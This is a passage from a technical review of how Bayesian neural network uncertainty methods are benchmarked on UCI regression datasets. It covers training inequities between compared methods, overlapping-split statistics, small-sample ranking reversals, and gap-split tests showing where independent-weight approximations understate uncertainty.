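| Energy | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.38 |
| Concrete | 5.67 | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Wine | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.20 |
| Power plant | 4.12 | 4.02 | 4.11 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.79 |
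| Naval | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.73 | −3.80 | −5.63 |
| Protein | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Year | 8.88 | 8.85 | 8.89 | 3.60 | 3.59 | 3.35 |

On six datasets, the ensemble had a better NLL than MC dropout but a worse RMSE. The differences were largest on energy and yacht. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to training their networks to minimise NLL instead of squared error. When they trained an ensemble on squared error, the RMSE fell from 2.09 to 1.61 on energy, which supports their explanation, but rose from 1.58 to 2.78 on yacht.

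The ensemble's predicted widths carry information about individual inputs. On the energy dataset, a constant width would give an NLL of 2.16 at the ensemble's RMSE, but the ensemble scored 1.38. Most of this gain came from the learned noise variance, since a single network predicting both a mean and a variance scored 1.61. Averaging accounted for more of the gain on Boston housing, where the single network scored 2.55 and the ensemble 2.41. MC dropout uses one noise variance for all inputs, and its NLL is within 0.07 nats of the constant-width value on the eight datasets where rounding allows the comparison.

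Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried ensembles that learned no noise variance and estimated uncertainty only from the disagreement between members. Five such networks had an NLL of 17.28 on Boston housing, and their 80% intervals on Year contained only 20% of the outcomes. These results are expected when the outcomes are noisy and the model omits the noise. On the simulated naval data, which contain almost no noise, disagreement alone scored −5.68, about as well as the full method. But it scored 9.54 on the energy data, which are also simulated. Some of the error on energy was probably common to all five networks, so it did not add to their disagreement.

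Gal and Ghahramani at first reported standard errors that were about 4.5 times too large. They corrected them in October 2016, and the standard error of the Boston RMSE, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.19. The factor is close to √20, as if they had reported the standard deviation across the 20 splits instead of the standard error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reprinted the uncorrected figures, and so did Farquhar in 2022. The larger error bars make some real differences between methods look like noise.

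### Choosing training data by predictive variance

Hernández-Lobato and Adams also ran an active learning experiment, in which the model chooses its own training examples. This tests more directly whether the spread is useful, because the choice depends on how the spread differs between inputs.

Hernández-Lobato and Adams used nine of the datasets, all except Year, and networks with ten hidden units. Each run began with 20 training rows and 100 test rows, and the remaining rows formed a pool with hidden targets. At each step, they used the model to choose one row from the pool, added that row and its target to the training set, and retrained the model from scratch. After nine additions, they recorded the test RMSE. They repeated the experiment 40 times with new random splits and compared the results with runs that added rows at random.

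The rule for choosing a row comes from information theory. The expected information about the weights w from observing y at input x is

H[y|x,D] − E_w(H[y|x,w])

where H is entropy. The second term is the entropy of the noise, which is the same for every x in their model. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πev), so the most informative row is the one with the largest predictive variance.

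| Dataset | PBP, random | PBP, chosen | HMC, random | HMC, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 5.39 | 4.06 | 4.64 | 3.21 |
| Boston housing | 6.72 | 5.48 | 5.75 | 5.16 |
| Energy | 3.74 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| Concrete | 12.42 | 11.89 | 10.56 | 11.48 |
| Wine | 0.945 | 0.809 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| Power plant | 5.31 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.80 |

For both methods, choosing by variance lowered the RMSE significantly on yacht, Boston housing, energy and power plant. With only 20 to 29 training rows, many rows in the pool are far from the training data, so this experiment depends much more on epistemic uncertainty than the log-likelihood test does. However, it includes no comparison with a rule that picks the row farthest from the training data, which needs no posterior and might work as well.

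The results also don't reliably show which method has the better posterior. On concrete, choosing points by variance raised HMC's RMSE by 0.92, several times the standard error, but lowered PBP's by about 0.5. Even a good posterior doesn't guarantee a benefit from active learning. On naval, PBP's RMSE was about 0.015 with or without active learning. Predicting the average for every row would give the same error, so the networks had learned almost nothing that active learning could improve.

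Farquhar explains that active learning is an unreliable test of posteriors because a model that selects unusual rows ends up with too many of them in its training set. He corrected for this by weighting each chosen example, and compared MC dropout with a variant of MFVI that reduces the scatter of the sampled network weights. On images of handwritten digits, the MFVI variant performed better than MC dropout without the correction and worse with it, although the correction has no direct effect on how well either method approximates the posterior. On images of clothing, the variant performed better both with and without the correction.

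He suggests that two errors partly cancel in the uncorrected version. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, while the surplus of hard examples makes it too high. How much they cancel depends on the network and the data. He proposes active testing as an alternative. It uses the model's uncertainty to choose which test examples to label when estimating a finished model's loss. He cautions that this may have its own problems.

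### Small classification datasets

UCI also hosts small classification datasets, but researchers have not settled on a standard set of them as they have for regression. Lafage and colleagues' library includes five, for predicting whether a bank customer will take out a deposit, which team will win a video game, whether a radio signal comes from a pulsar, whether a website visitor will buy something, and whether an email is spam. The library scores classifiers by accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE.

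The pulsar dataset has 17,898 signals, of which 1,639 (9.2%) come from pulsars. A model that gives every signal a 9.2% chance of being a pulsar has an accuracy of 90.8%, a Brier score of 0.083 and an NLL of 0.31, so a network is useful only if it improves on that Brier score and NLL.

Farquhar used another UCI dataset, Iris, to test his argument that correlations between weights matter less in deeper networks. Iris contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The mean-field approximation matched a Gaussian with all the correlations after two layers, as the argument predicts. However, a random tenth of the dataset is only 15 flowers, so one more mistake would lower accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Classification on this scale therefore detects only large differences between methods.

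### Later use and the case for the benchmark

The benchmark is still in use. Amirkhanian and Huber (2025), in *From Overfitting to Reliability*, call it "the standard benchmark for BNN models" and use it to test a method with heavier-tailed weight distributions. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested their mini-batch sampler on the building energy records, among other data.

Researchers often change the protocol, though. *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses seven of the datasets, ten splits and two hidden layers. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) focuses on the five smallest datasets, on the grounds that Bayesian methods should matter most when data are scarce.

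Amirkhanian and Huber kept the 90% splits and the 50 hidden units but did not normalise the data, because they believe normalisation removes signs that an input is unusual. They also trained most methods, including PBP, for a single pass. Their RMSE for PBP on yacht is 205, about 200 times the original figure. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same procedure.

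The main practical argument for the benchmark is that it runs quickly. In the original experiments, PBP took between 12 seconds and 8 minutes per split on every dataset except Year, where it took 1.7 hours. Researchers can therefore repeat the test many times and try many settings, which is rarely feasible with large image models.

The networks are also small enough for HMC, so researchers can check faster approximations against it on real data. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (2016) includes HMC results for networks with one hidden layer. *Variational Bayesian Bow tie Neural Networks with Shrinkage* (2024) compares HMC with several variational methods on five small UCI datasets, again with 50 hidden units. HMC performed best overall but required much more computation.

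Farquhar criticizes this benchmark but argues for keeping regression tests. He objects that its networks have fewer than 2,000 weights and its datasets have between 4 and 16 features, figures that don't cover the Year dataset. At this size, the particular advantages of neural networks hardly matter, and methods designed for large networks are at a disadvantage. His own MFVI variant did worse on the benchmark than methods that require more computation.

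But Farquhar also thinks research on BNNs has concentrated too much on image classification. If every wrong label counts as the same loss, a classifier can't lose more than that on one case, while a regression error has no upper limit. The RMSE of 205 on yacht is an example, since the largest value in that dataset is about 62. He adds that there are specific reasons to expect many current methods to do worse on regression, and he wants any replacement for the UCI datasets to include other regression problems.

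The benchmark can also show when predicted widths are badly wrong. On the power plant dataset, Farquhar's MFVI networks had the same RMSE as MC dropout, 4.02, but a log-likelihood of −7.54, compared with −2.80 for dropout. Since the accuracy was equal, the gap of 4.74 nats suggests a serious fault in the MFVI networks' predicted widths. The gap could also come from a difference in how the scores were calculated, because Farquhar took the dropout results from earlier work.

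## Why method rankings on these datasets are unstable

Researchers often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers, as Farquhar did for MC dropout, because rerunning every method takes time. The copied scores may come from networks with much less training. Even when one team runs all the methods, the scores depend on which rows are in the test set and how many are used for training. Any of these factors can put the wrong method first, even if every test input is familiar.

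### Unequal training

*On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) found that researchers had been running the UCI test in two incompatible ways. Some trained each network for 40 passes through the data, to also compare training times. Others trained until the network stopped improving, then compared their scores with published scores from the 40-pass version.

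VMG, a form of variational inference that keeps some correlations between weights, was one method that gained from this. It was trained to convergence and compared with the published MC dropout scores. Two later methods were compared only with VMG: HS-BNN, which uses a different prior, and PBP-MV, which adds correlations between weights to PBP.

Mukhoti and colleagues retrained MC dropout for 4,000 passes on every dataset except Year. In the version shown below, they chose the dropout rate and the noise precision using a fifth of the training rows. They copied the competing methods' scores from the original papers.

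| Dataset | RMSE: dropout, 2016 | RMSE: dropout, retrained | RMSE: PBP-MV | NLL: dropout, 2016 | NLL: dropout, retrained | NLL: PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.11 | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.99 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 4.82 | 5.08 | 3.04 | 2.93 | 3.04 |
| Wine | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
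| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.95 | −1.14 | −1.28 |
| Power plant | 4.02 | 4.01 | 3.91 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Naval | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −4.45 | −4.85 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.27 | 3.94 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.77 |

With 4,000 training passes, dropout's RMSE fell by two thirds on energy and by 40% on yacht. VMG's RMSE was 0.54 on energy and 0.71 on yacht, so the longer training eliminated its large lead over dropout. Mukhoti and colleagues say dropout was originally trained for 40 passes, although Gal and Ghahramani had used ten times as many passes as PBP. Both figures are far below 4,000.

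Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that dropout outperforms VMG, HS-BNN and stochastic gradient HMC and is a close second to PBP-MV, but their tables support a weaker claim. PBP-MV has a better NLL than dropout on five of the nine datasets. VMG is ahead of dropout on energy (1.06) and protein (2.84), and HS-BNN is well ahead on naval (−5.52). Stochastic gradient HMC with adaptive step sizes has the best NLL on yacht (1.10), though it is behind dropout on the other three datasets for which its results are reported.

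Longer training also moved dropout up the log-likelihood ranking by improving its mean predictions, without making its uncertainty estimates more informative. By the constant-width formula, the fall in RMSE on energy should have lowered the NLL by 1.12 nats, but the NLL fell by only 0.78. At an RMSE of 0.54, using the same optimal width for every prediction would result in an NLL of 0.80, compared with dropout's 1.21.

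The new comparison may favour dropout, since the other methods got no extra training or tuning. For example, deep ensembles had an NLL of 1.38 on the energy dataset, far better than dropout's original 1.99, but the retrained dropout networks reached 1.21. The ensemble members had trained for only 40 passes, and Mukhoti and colleagues did not retrain them.

Later work also copied scores from earlier papers. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses the retrained dropout scores, for fairness, but takes its deep ensemble scores from the original paper. Those ensembles trained for 40 passes, while the new method trained for 2,000. The new method's noise precision came from 40 rounds of automatic search, each with five-fold cross-validation, repeated for each of 20 splits, which adds up to 4,000 training runs per dataset.

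Averaging results from several papers doesn't remove the problem. Bui and colleagues averaged each method's UCI ranks across papers, and MC dropout came second to last, with an average rank of 12.1. If the papers trained dropout for less time than the other methods, averaging their ranks preserves the error. Filos and colleagues, who discuss this ranking, also suspect that the benchmark has steered research towards methods that suit tiny networks and away from improving ensembles and dropout.

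### Small and overlapping splits

A tenth of the yacht dataset is about 31 rows, each for one hull at one speed. If 30 of them have errors of 0.5 and one has an error of 4, the RMSE is 0.87, compared with 0.50 if all 31 errors were 0.5. A single row can therefore lower a method's ranking.

The usual remedy is to average scores over 20 random splits, but the splits overlap, so the scores are not independent. Any two training sets share about 90% of their rows, and each row appears in two of the 20 test sets on average. The standard error in published tables is s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the scores over J splits, and this formula assumes the scores are independent.

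Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, work out the effect of this overlap. If a single score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ, the mean of J scores has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The scatter across splits, s², estimates only σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever the splits have in common does not vary between them. Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the fraction of rows in the test set, which gives

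Var(mean) ≈ (1/J + n₂/n₁) s²

for n₁ training rows and n₂ test rows. With 20 splits of 90% and 10%, the bracket is 1/20 + 1/9, or 0.161, instead of 0.05. The standard error is then about 1.8 times the published one. More splits help little, since even with a thousand of them the standard error would still be about s/3.

The approximation for ρ assumes that the loss on a test row doesn't depend on which rows were in the training set. The true correlation may be higher or lower, so the factor of 1.8 is a rough guide. Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by drawing 500 samples of 300 rows each from a letter-recognition dataset and comparing a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. When two methods perform equally well, a test at the 10% level should give a false positive 10% of the time. The uncorrected test gave false positives far more often, while the corrected test's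 rate was close to 10% or slightly below.

On yacht, the RMSE is 0.67 for retrained dropout and 0.81 for PBP-MV, with published standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06. If the two RMSE estimates are independent, the gap is 1.8 standard errors before the correction for overlapping splits and 1.0 after it, so it is unclear which method is more accurate. On energy, dropout's improvement from 1.66 to 0.54 is still more than eight corrected standard errors, so overlapping splits cannot explain it.

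Another team that draws its own 20 splits may also reach a different conclusion. In *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, Bouckaert and Frank (2004) say a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the random partition of the data. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Bouckaert and Frank chose the corrected test of Nadeau and Bengio because of their work on replicability.

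### Little training data

A ranking can also change with the number of training rows. In a preprint from April 2026, Zhan and colleagues studied this on energy, concrete, kin8nm, yacht and a synthetic dataset with eight inputs. They reserved a fixed 30% of each dataset for testing. They then drew 50 random training sets of each size (30, 50, 100, 200 and 500 rows) from the rest, as far as the dataset allowed. They trained six methods from scratch on every training set: a MAP network with a learned noise variance, MC dropout, SWAG, MFVI, deep ensembles and conformal prediction. All used two hidden layers of 64 units.

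They then fitted a hierarchical model to the scores, mainly CRPS, which punishes extreme misses less than log-likelihood does. The score of method m on training set i is

y_mi ~ N(μ_m + γ_i, σ_m²)

μ_m is the method's average score at that training size, γ_i is the effect of training set i shared by all methods, and σ_m is the method's remaining scatter. Each method has its own σ_m, so methods with highly variable scores don't make comparisons between more consistent methods less precise. The posterior gives a probability that one method's μ is lower (better) than another's. The table shows this probability for MC dropout against deep ensembles.

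| Training rows | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 500 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

On the energy dataset, dropout is almost certainly better with 50 training rows and almost certainly worse with 200. On the concrete dataset, 200 rows are not enough to tell which method is better. Zhan and colleagues conclude that no single sample size makes rankings reliable on all datasets.

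They also say that the reversal on the synthetic data is "invisible from mean CRPS values alone", but their own table contradicts this. At n = 30 the mean CRPS is 0.240 for dropout and 0.223 for ensembles, and at n = 50 it is 0.192 for dropout and 0.206 for ensembles. The order also reverses on energy, where dropout and ensembles have means of 0.139 and 0.164 at n = 50, and 0.095 and 0.090 at n = 200. The means alone don't show how certain each ordering is, but ordinary standard errors give most of that information, and the hierarchical model adds little. Dividing each gap by √((s_A² + s_B²)/50), where s_A and s_B are the published standard deviations, and reading the result off a normal distribution gives an approximate probability that dropout has the lower mean CRPS. This is 0.01 at n = 30 and 1.00 at n = 50 for the synthetic data, and at n = 200 it is 0.01 for energy and 0.46 for concrete.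 The reversals would be hard to see in a study that trained each method on only one set of rows per size.

### The minimum detectable difference

A probability of 1.00 means that one method's average over many training sets is better. It doesn't mean that a new experiment with one training set would show this. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that would have the right sign in a new experiment with probability γ:

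MDD = z_γ √(Var(μ_A − μ_B) + σ_A² + σ_B²)

The variance term is the remaining doubt about the average gap, and the other two terms are the scatter of single runs. For γ = 80%, z_γ is 0.84. (An appendix gives 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but the published results fit 0.84.)

On the synthetic data at n = 50, the observed gap of 0.015 is smaller than the minimum detectable difference of 0.021. Dropout's average is almost certainly better, but the probability that it would come out ahead in a new experiment is only 72%. Zhan and colleagues estimate that raising this probability to 80% requires at least 200 training rows. For energy at n = 200, the ensembles' average is better by only 0.005. Applying the same formula to the published figures gives them a probability of about 62%, so more than a third of such experiments would produce the opposite ranking.

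### Limits of the small-sample results

The training sets for the 50 runs at each size overlap, as the UCI splits do. On concrete at n = 500, two training sets share 69% of their rows on average. All runs on a dataset also use the same test rows (only 93 for yacht), so the scatter between runs doesn't include variation from the choice of test set. The probabilities near 0 and 1 therefore apply to these particular test rows, and might be less extreme with a different test set.

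Some networks also seem to have trained badly. The MAP network's predicted variances collapsed towards zero, and its 90% intervals contained less than 5% of the synthetic outcomes at every size. The ensembles' CRPS on kin8nm rose from 0.466 at n = 100 to 0.537 at n = 500, when more data should have lowered it. Overfitting could explain both problems. If so, stopping the training earlier might have reversed the ranking on kin8nm, where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found ensembles better than dropout by both RMSE and NLL. Zhan and colleagues also excluded failed SWAG runs, which were 42% of runs on the synthetic data at n = 30, so their results make SWAG look more dependable than it was.

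On the concrete dataset, the conformal intervals covered 93% of outcomes at n = 30 but only 59% at n = 500. Zhan and colleagues treat this as evidence that conformal prediction's performance varies between datasets. But if the test rows were exchangeable with the training rows, average coverage should have stayed close to 90% with a calibration set of 100 rows. Either the calibration contains an error, or the fixed test set differs systematically from the rest of the data, as it would if the split followed the order of rows in the file. If the test set does differ, the concrete comparison is partly a test on unfamiliar inputs.

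### What a fair comparison needs

Mukhoti and colleagues recommend identical experimental setups, but methods that share the same settings may not be equally well tuned. *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018) describes a comparison in which a standard variational method ran with the new method's learning rates, "for a fair comparison", although further tuning could have improved the standard method's results. A better rule is to give every method the same budget for finding its own settings, using only training rows. Papers need to state whether that budget is a number of trials or an amount of computation, because with equal computation an ensemble of five networks can try only a fifth as many settings as a single network.

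All methods should also run on the same splits, so that their scores can be compared split by split. A split with a few very difficult rows raises every method's error, and subtracting one method's score from another's removes most of this shared effect. If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25 across splits and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.11. If the methods ran on unrelated splits, it would be 0.35. Published tables usually give a standard error for each method but not for the differences, so readers can't calculate how precise the paired comparison is.

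The correction for overlap still applies to paired differences. Suppose one method's RMSE is lower by an average of 0.10 over 20 splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The usual t statistic is 2.98, above the 2.09 needed for significance at the 5% level. The corrected statistic is 1.66, so the evidence is inconclusive.

A single score is also not enough to compare methods. On the synthetic data at n = 50, dropout had the best CRPS, while conformal prediction, with a Gaussian fitted to its intervals, had the best NLL. Zhan and colleagues compared the rankings by CRPS and by an interval score using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The median τ was about 0.58 at n = 30 and 0.75 at n = 500. The comparison should also include coverage, because the top-ranked method can still be poor. MFVI had the best CRPS on concrete at n = 500,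 yet its 90% intervals contained only 55% of the outcomes.

Finally, the comparison needs strong baselines that aren't BNNs. Neither Mukhoti and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues include a non-neural method, even though Farquhar's objection to the benchmark is that neural networks have no important advantage on such data. A Gaussian process is an obvious candidate. It puts a distribution directly on functions, using a kernel k(x, x′) that states how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. With noise variance σ², its prediction at x has

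mean = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

epistemic variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where y is the training outcomes, K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k(x) contains those between x and each training input. For a given kernel and noise variance this is the exact posterior, so there is no approximate inference to blame for a bad score. On concrete, K has 927 rows and columns, which a laptop can handle in under a second. On Year it would have about 215 billion entries, so a Gaussian process would need approximations of its own.

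Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, are another strong standard method for tables of this size, and some versions predict a whole distribution. More recent tabular models such as TabPFN are neural networks trained in advance on many artificial tables, and they predict from a new table without further training. If a BNN ranks first among BNNs but loses to these methods, its ranking is no reason to use it on tabular data. However, the UCI datasets are public and widely used, so developers may have chosen a pretrained model's design partly by its results on them, which would give it an unfair advantage in the comparison.

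## Tests between and beyond the training data

Even with equal tuning and many repeated splits, random splits compare models only on familiar inputs. The test rows come from the same distribution as the training rows, so most have close neighbours in the training set. Two models that make identical predictions near the training rows will score almost the same on a random split, even if one has intervals that become ten times wider elsewhere and the other has intervals of the same width everywhere.

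Claims about uncertainty are still usually based on random splits of the data. For example, in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a BNN that sums functions that each depend on a few features. Their main comparison of its uncertainty estimates with those of other Bayesian models uses five random 80%/20% splits of each dataset.

To distinguish the two models above, a test must include inputs from regions with no training data. It must also include the true outcomes for those inputs, because without them nobody can check whether the wider intervals are the right width.

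### Gap splits

Foong and colleagues use the UCI datasets to test predictions in gaps between training data. They sort the rows by one input feature, hold out the middle third as the test set and train on the rest. They repeat this for every feature, so the six features of the yacht data give six splits. They choose each method's settings using a tenth of the training rows, which all lie outside the gap, so tuning can't fit the prediction intervals to the test data.

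The size of the gap depends on the feature. The naval data have 1,326 rows for each of nine ship speeds, so splitting by speed removes exactly the three middle speeds from the training set. In the energy data, building height has only two values. Splitting by height puts 128 buildings of each height in the test set and leaves 256 of each in the training set, so there is no gap in height. The splits also don't deliberately test unfamiliar combinations of features, such as the large house with few rooms in the earlier example.

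The table shows average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) for networks with one hidden layer of either 50 ReLUs or 50 smooth tanh units.

| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Power plant, random | Power plant, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, ReLU | −1.02 | −67.81 | 5.75 | −885.51 | −2.82 | −2.84 |
| MAP, tanh | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 | −2.85 | −2.89 |
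| MFVI, ReLU | −0.75 | −42.43 | 6.04 | −1,961.52 | −2.82 | −2.88 |
| MFVI, tanh | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 | −2.86 | −2.88 |
| Variational inference with correlations, tanh | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 | −2.88 | −2.88 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 | −2.83 | −2.89 |
| Sampled Laplace, tanh | −2.77 | −14.08 | 3.19 | 2.20 | −3.41 | −3.45 |

MFVI and linearised Laplace did best on the random splits. In the gaps, MFVI failed about as badly as the MAP network. Among the tanh networks, the MAP network scored 98 nats below linearised Laplace on the energy dataset and 245 nats below it on the naval dataset.

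Losses this large come from confident errors. The ReLU MAP network's score on the random naval splits corresponds to a constant predictive width of about 0.0008. If the width is the same in the gap, a score of −886 implies typical errors of about 0.03, or 42 times that width. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019) reports RMSEs of 0.02 to 0.03 for MAP networks on the gap splits. The target has a standard deviation of 0.015, so these networks were less accurate than always predicting the average.

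Foong and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace is the only method that performs well on the random splits and avoids catastrophic failure in the gaps. It did far better than MAP and MFVI, but its score on naval still fell by 22 nats. Neither paper includes the simplest baseline, which predicts the training average with the training standard deviation for every row. If outcomes in the gaps are distributed roughly like those in the training data, the constant-width formula gives this baseline a log-likelihood of about 2.8 on naval and about −3.7 on energy, where the standard deviation is about 10. Every method in the table scores below this baseline on both gaps.

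Sampled Laplace and variational inference with correlations came closest to the baseline on the naval gaps. They did relatively well there because their predictions were vague everywhere. On the random naval splits, they scored only 0.4 and 0.6 nats above the baseline, while linearised Laplace scored 3.6 above.

The averages also hide differences between splits. The ReLU MAP network's score on the energy dataset has a standard error of 39 over eight splits. Very poor scores on two or three splits and acceptable scores on the rest would produce figures like these.

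On the other seven datasets no method failed catastrophically, and MAP was competitive on power plant, protein and wine. MFVI with ReLUs scored −0.96 on wine with both kinds of split. A gap is a hard test only if the true function inside it is hard to predict from the training rows. A power plant's output falls almost linearly as the air gets warmer, so a network that interpolates smoothly across the gap is nearly right. Wider intervals would then lower the score, as they did for HMC on the cubic in Yao and colleagues' comparison.

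The two datasets with catastrophic failures, energy and naval, are both simulated and contain little noise. A network trained on such data learns a very small noise variance, so a moderate error in the gap lowers the log-likelihood by many nats. The failures are real, but their size in nats partly reflects the low noise.

### Why independent weights fail in a gap

MFVI's failure fits the proof by Foong and colleagues about independent output weights, which takes only a few steps. Take a network with one hidden layer whose input weights are fixed. Hidden unit i receives a_i(x), a linear function of the input, and the output is f(x) = Σ W_i φ(a_i(x)) + b, where φ is the ReLU. If the output weights W_i and the constant b are independent, their variances add:

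Var[f(x)] = Σ_i Var[W_i] φ(a_i(x))² + Var[b]

The ReLU of a linear function is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. It is also never negative, so its square is also convex, as is any sum of such squares with non-negative coefficients. The variance at any point between two clusters therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters. This holds for any independent distributions, Gaussian or not.

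For example, consider a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = W₁ max(0, x) + W₂ max(0, −x) + b

and ten training points at x = −1 and ten at x = 1. The noise variance is 1, and W₁, W₂ and b each have a prior variance of 1. The data give information about W₂ + b, the output at −1, and W₁ + b, the output at 1. If b rises and both weights fall by the same amount, these two sums stay the same, but the output at x = 0, which is b, changes. The exact posterior allows for such changes. The best independent Gaussians have variances of 1/11 for each weight and 1/21 for b, which gives the following epistemic variances.

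| Input | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| At the clusters, x = −1 or 1 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| In the gap, x = 0 | 0.355 | 0.048 |
| Far outside, x = 5 | 6.73 | 2.32 |

In the gap, the exact variance is nearly four times its value at the clusters. If the weights are treated as independent, the variance in the gap is only about a third of what the same approximation gives at the clusters, and about a seventh of the exact variance in the gap.

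In practice the input weights are also uncertain, and they set the position of each ReLU's kink, the point where it starts to rise. Suppose the training outputs are 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. The function s·max(0, x − k) fits both points for any kink k from −1 up to just below 1, as long as the slope s is 1/(1 − k). With k = 0 and s = 1, the output at x = 0 is 0. With k = −0.5 and s = 2/3, it is 1/3. But if k moves to −0.5 while s stays at 1, the output at x = 1 becomes 1.5, and the function no longer fits the data.

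Independent distributions for k and s must therefore either fit the data badly or keep both values nearly fixed. According to Foong and colleagues, MFVI in practice switches off some hidden units, which lets it fit the data while fixing as few weights as possible.

They checked the explanation on two clusters of noisy points from a sine wave, with a gap between them. They trained one ReLU network with independent distributions for all weights, a second with independent distributions for the output weights only, and a third with an exact posterior over the output weights and fixed input weights. The variance was convex for the first two and rose in the gap for the third. So the independence of the output weights causes the problem, even though the proof doesn't cover the first network. For a tanh network on the same data, HMC also gave wider predictions in the gap, while MFVI's were about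 as narrow there as at the data. So the model allows wider predictions in the gap, and the approximation makes them too narrow.

### Dropout and deeper networks

Foong, Burt and colleagues extended these results in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussians for all its weights, including the input weights. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a third lies between them and nearer to the origin than either, the variance at the third can't exceed the sum of the variances at the other two.

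Each hidden unit's contribution to the variance grows with both the mean and the standard deviation of what the unit receives. Moving outwards from the third input raises the standard deviation in either direction, and the mean doesn't fall in at least one direction. Each unit therefore contributes no more at the third input than at one of the outer inputs. Adding up the contributions shows that the variance at the third input is at most the sum of the variances at the outer two. For example, if the epistemic variance is 0.05 at x = −1 and x = 1, it is at most 0.10 anywhere between them. After normalisation, the origin is the average of the training data, so it often lies between clusters.

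MC dropout has the same problem. If it drops only hidden units and keeps each with probability p, the variance of the output is

p(1 − p) Σ_i w_i² φ(a_i(x))²

Ober and Rasmussen tested MC dropout on the gap splits, and its log-likelihood on the energy dataset fell from −1.89 on random splits to −20.71. They believe this was the first evidence from a real dataset that dropout fails catastrophically in gaps. On the naval dataset, it scored 2.46 in the gaps, but its score on random splits was only 3.31, not far above the roughly 2.8 that a constant prediction scores there. As with sampled Laplace, vague predictions probably kept it from failing badly in the gaps.

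*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) responds to the case against independent weights and argues, as described earlier, that a second hidden layer restores the lost flexibility. Foong, Burt and colleagues prove a similar result about the mean and variance, but in their experiments with deeper networks, MFVI could still be overconfident between clusters of training data.

Results on the gap splits suggest that one extra layer helps too little. Adding a second hidden layer of ReLUs raised MFVI's score on naval from −1,962 to −1,119 in Foong and colleagues' experiments and from −1,318 to −1,091 in Ober and Rasmussen's. The average on energy also rose, from −42 to −23 and from −83 to −12 respectively, but the standard errors are too large to be sure of an improvement. These networks had only 50 units per layer, while the theorems require sufficiently wide layers and Farquhar's argument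 is mainly about large networks. The results therefore don't refute the argument, but they show that it is little reason to trust MFVI on networks of the size the UCI benchmark uses.

### Far outside the data

Convexity doesn't stop the variance from growing outside the data. In the two-unit example, independent weights give a variance at x = 5 that is 17 times the variance at the clusters. Kristiadi and colleagues' analysis of ReLU networks with Gaussian weights suggests the same growth. The spread of almost any such network will widen if the test inputs are far enough from the data, so the network can appear to pass even when its spread in a gap is a seventh of what it should be.

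A good result in gaps doesn't guarantee a good result far from the data either. A tanh unit levels off at −1 or 1 for large inputs. Far from the data, in almost every direction, all the hidden units have levelled off, and the output hardly responds to small changes in the input weights. The variance that linearised Laplace gives a tanh network therefore approaches a constant. Linearised Laplace with tanh units did best in the gap splits, yet it would give a 9,000-square-metre house almost the same interval as a 4,500-square-metre one if both are far enough outside the data.

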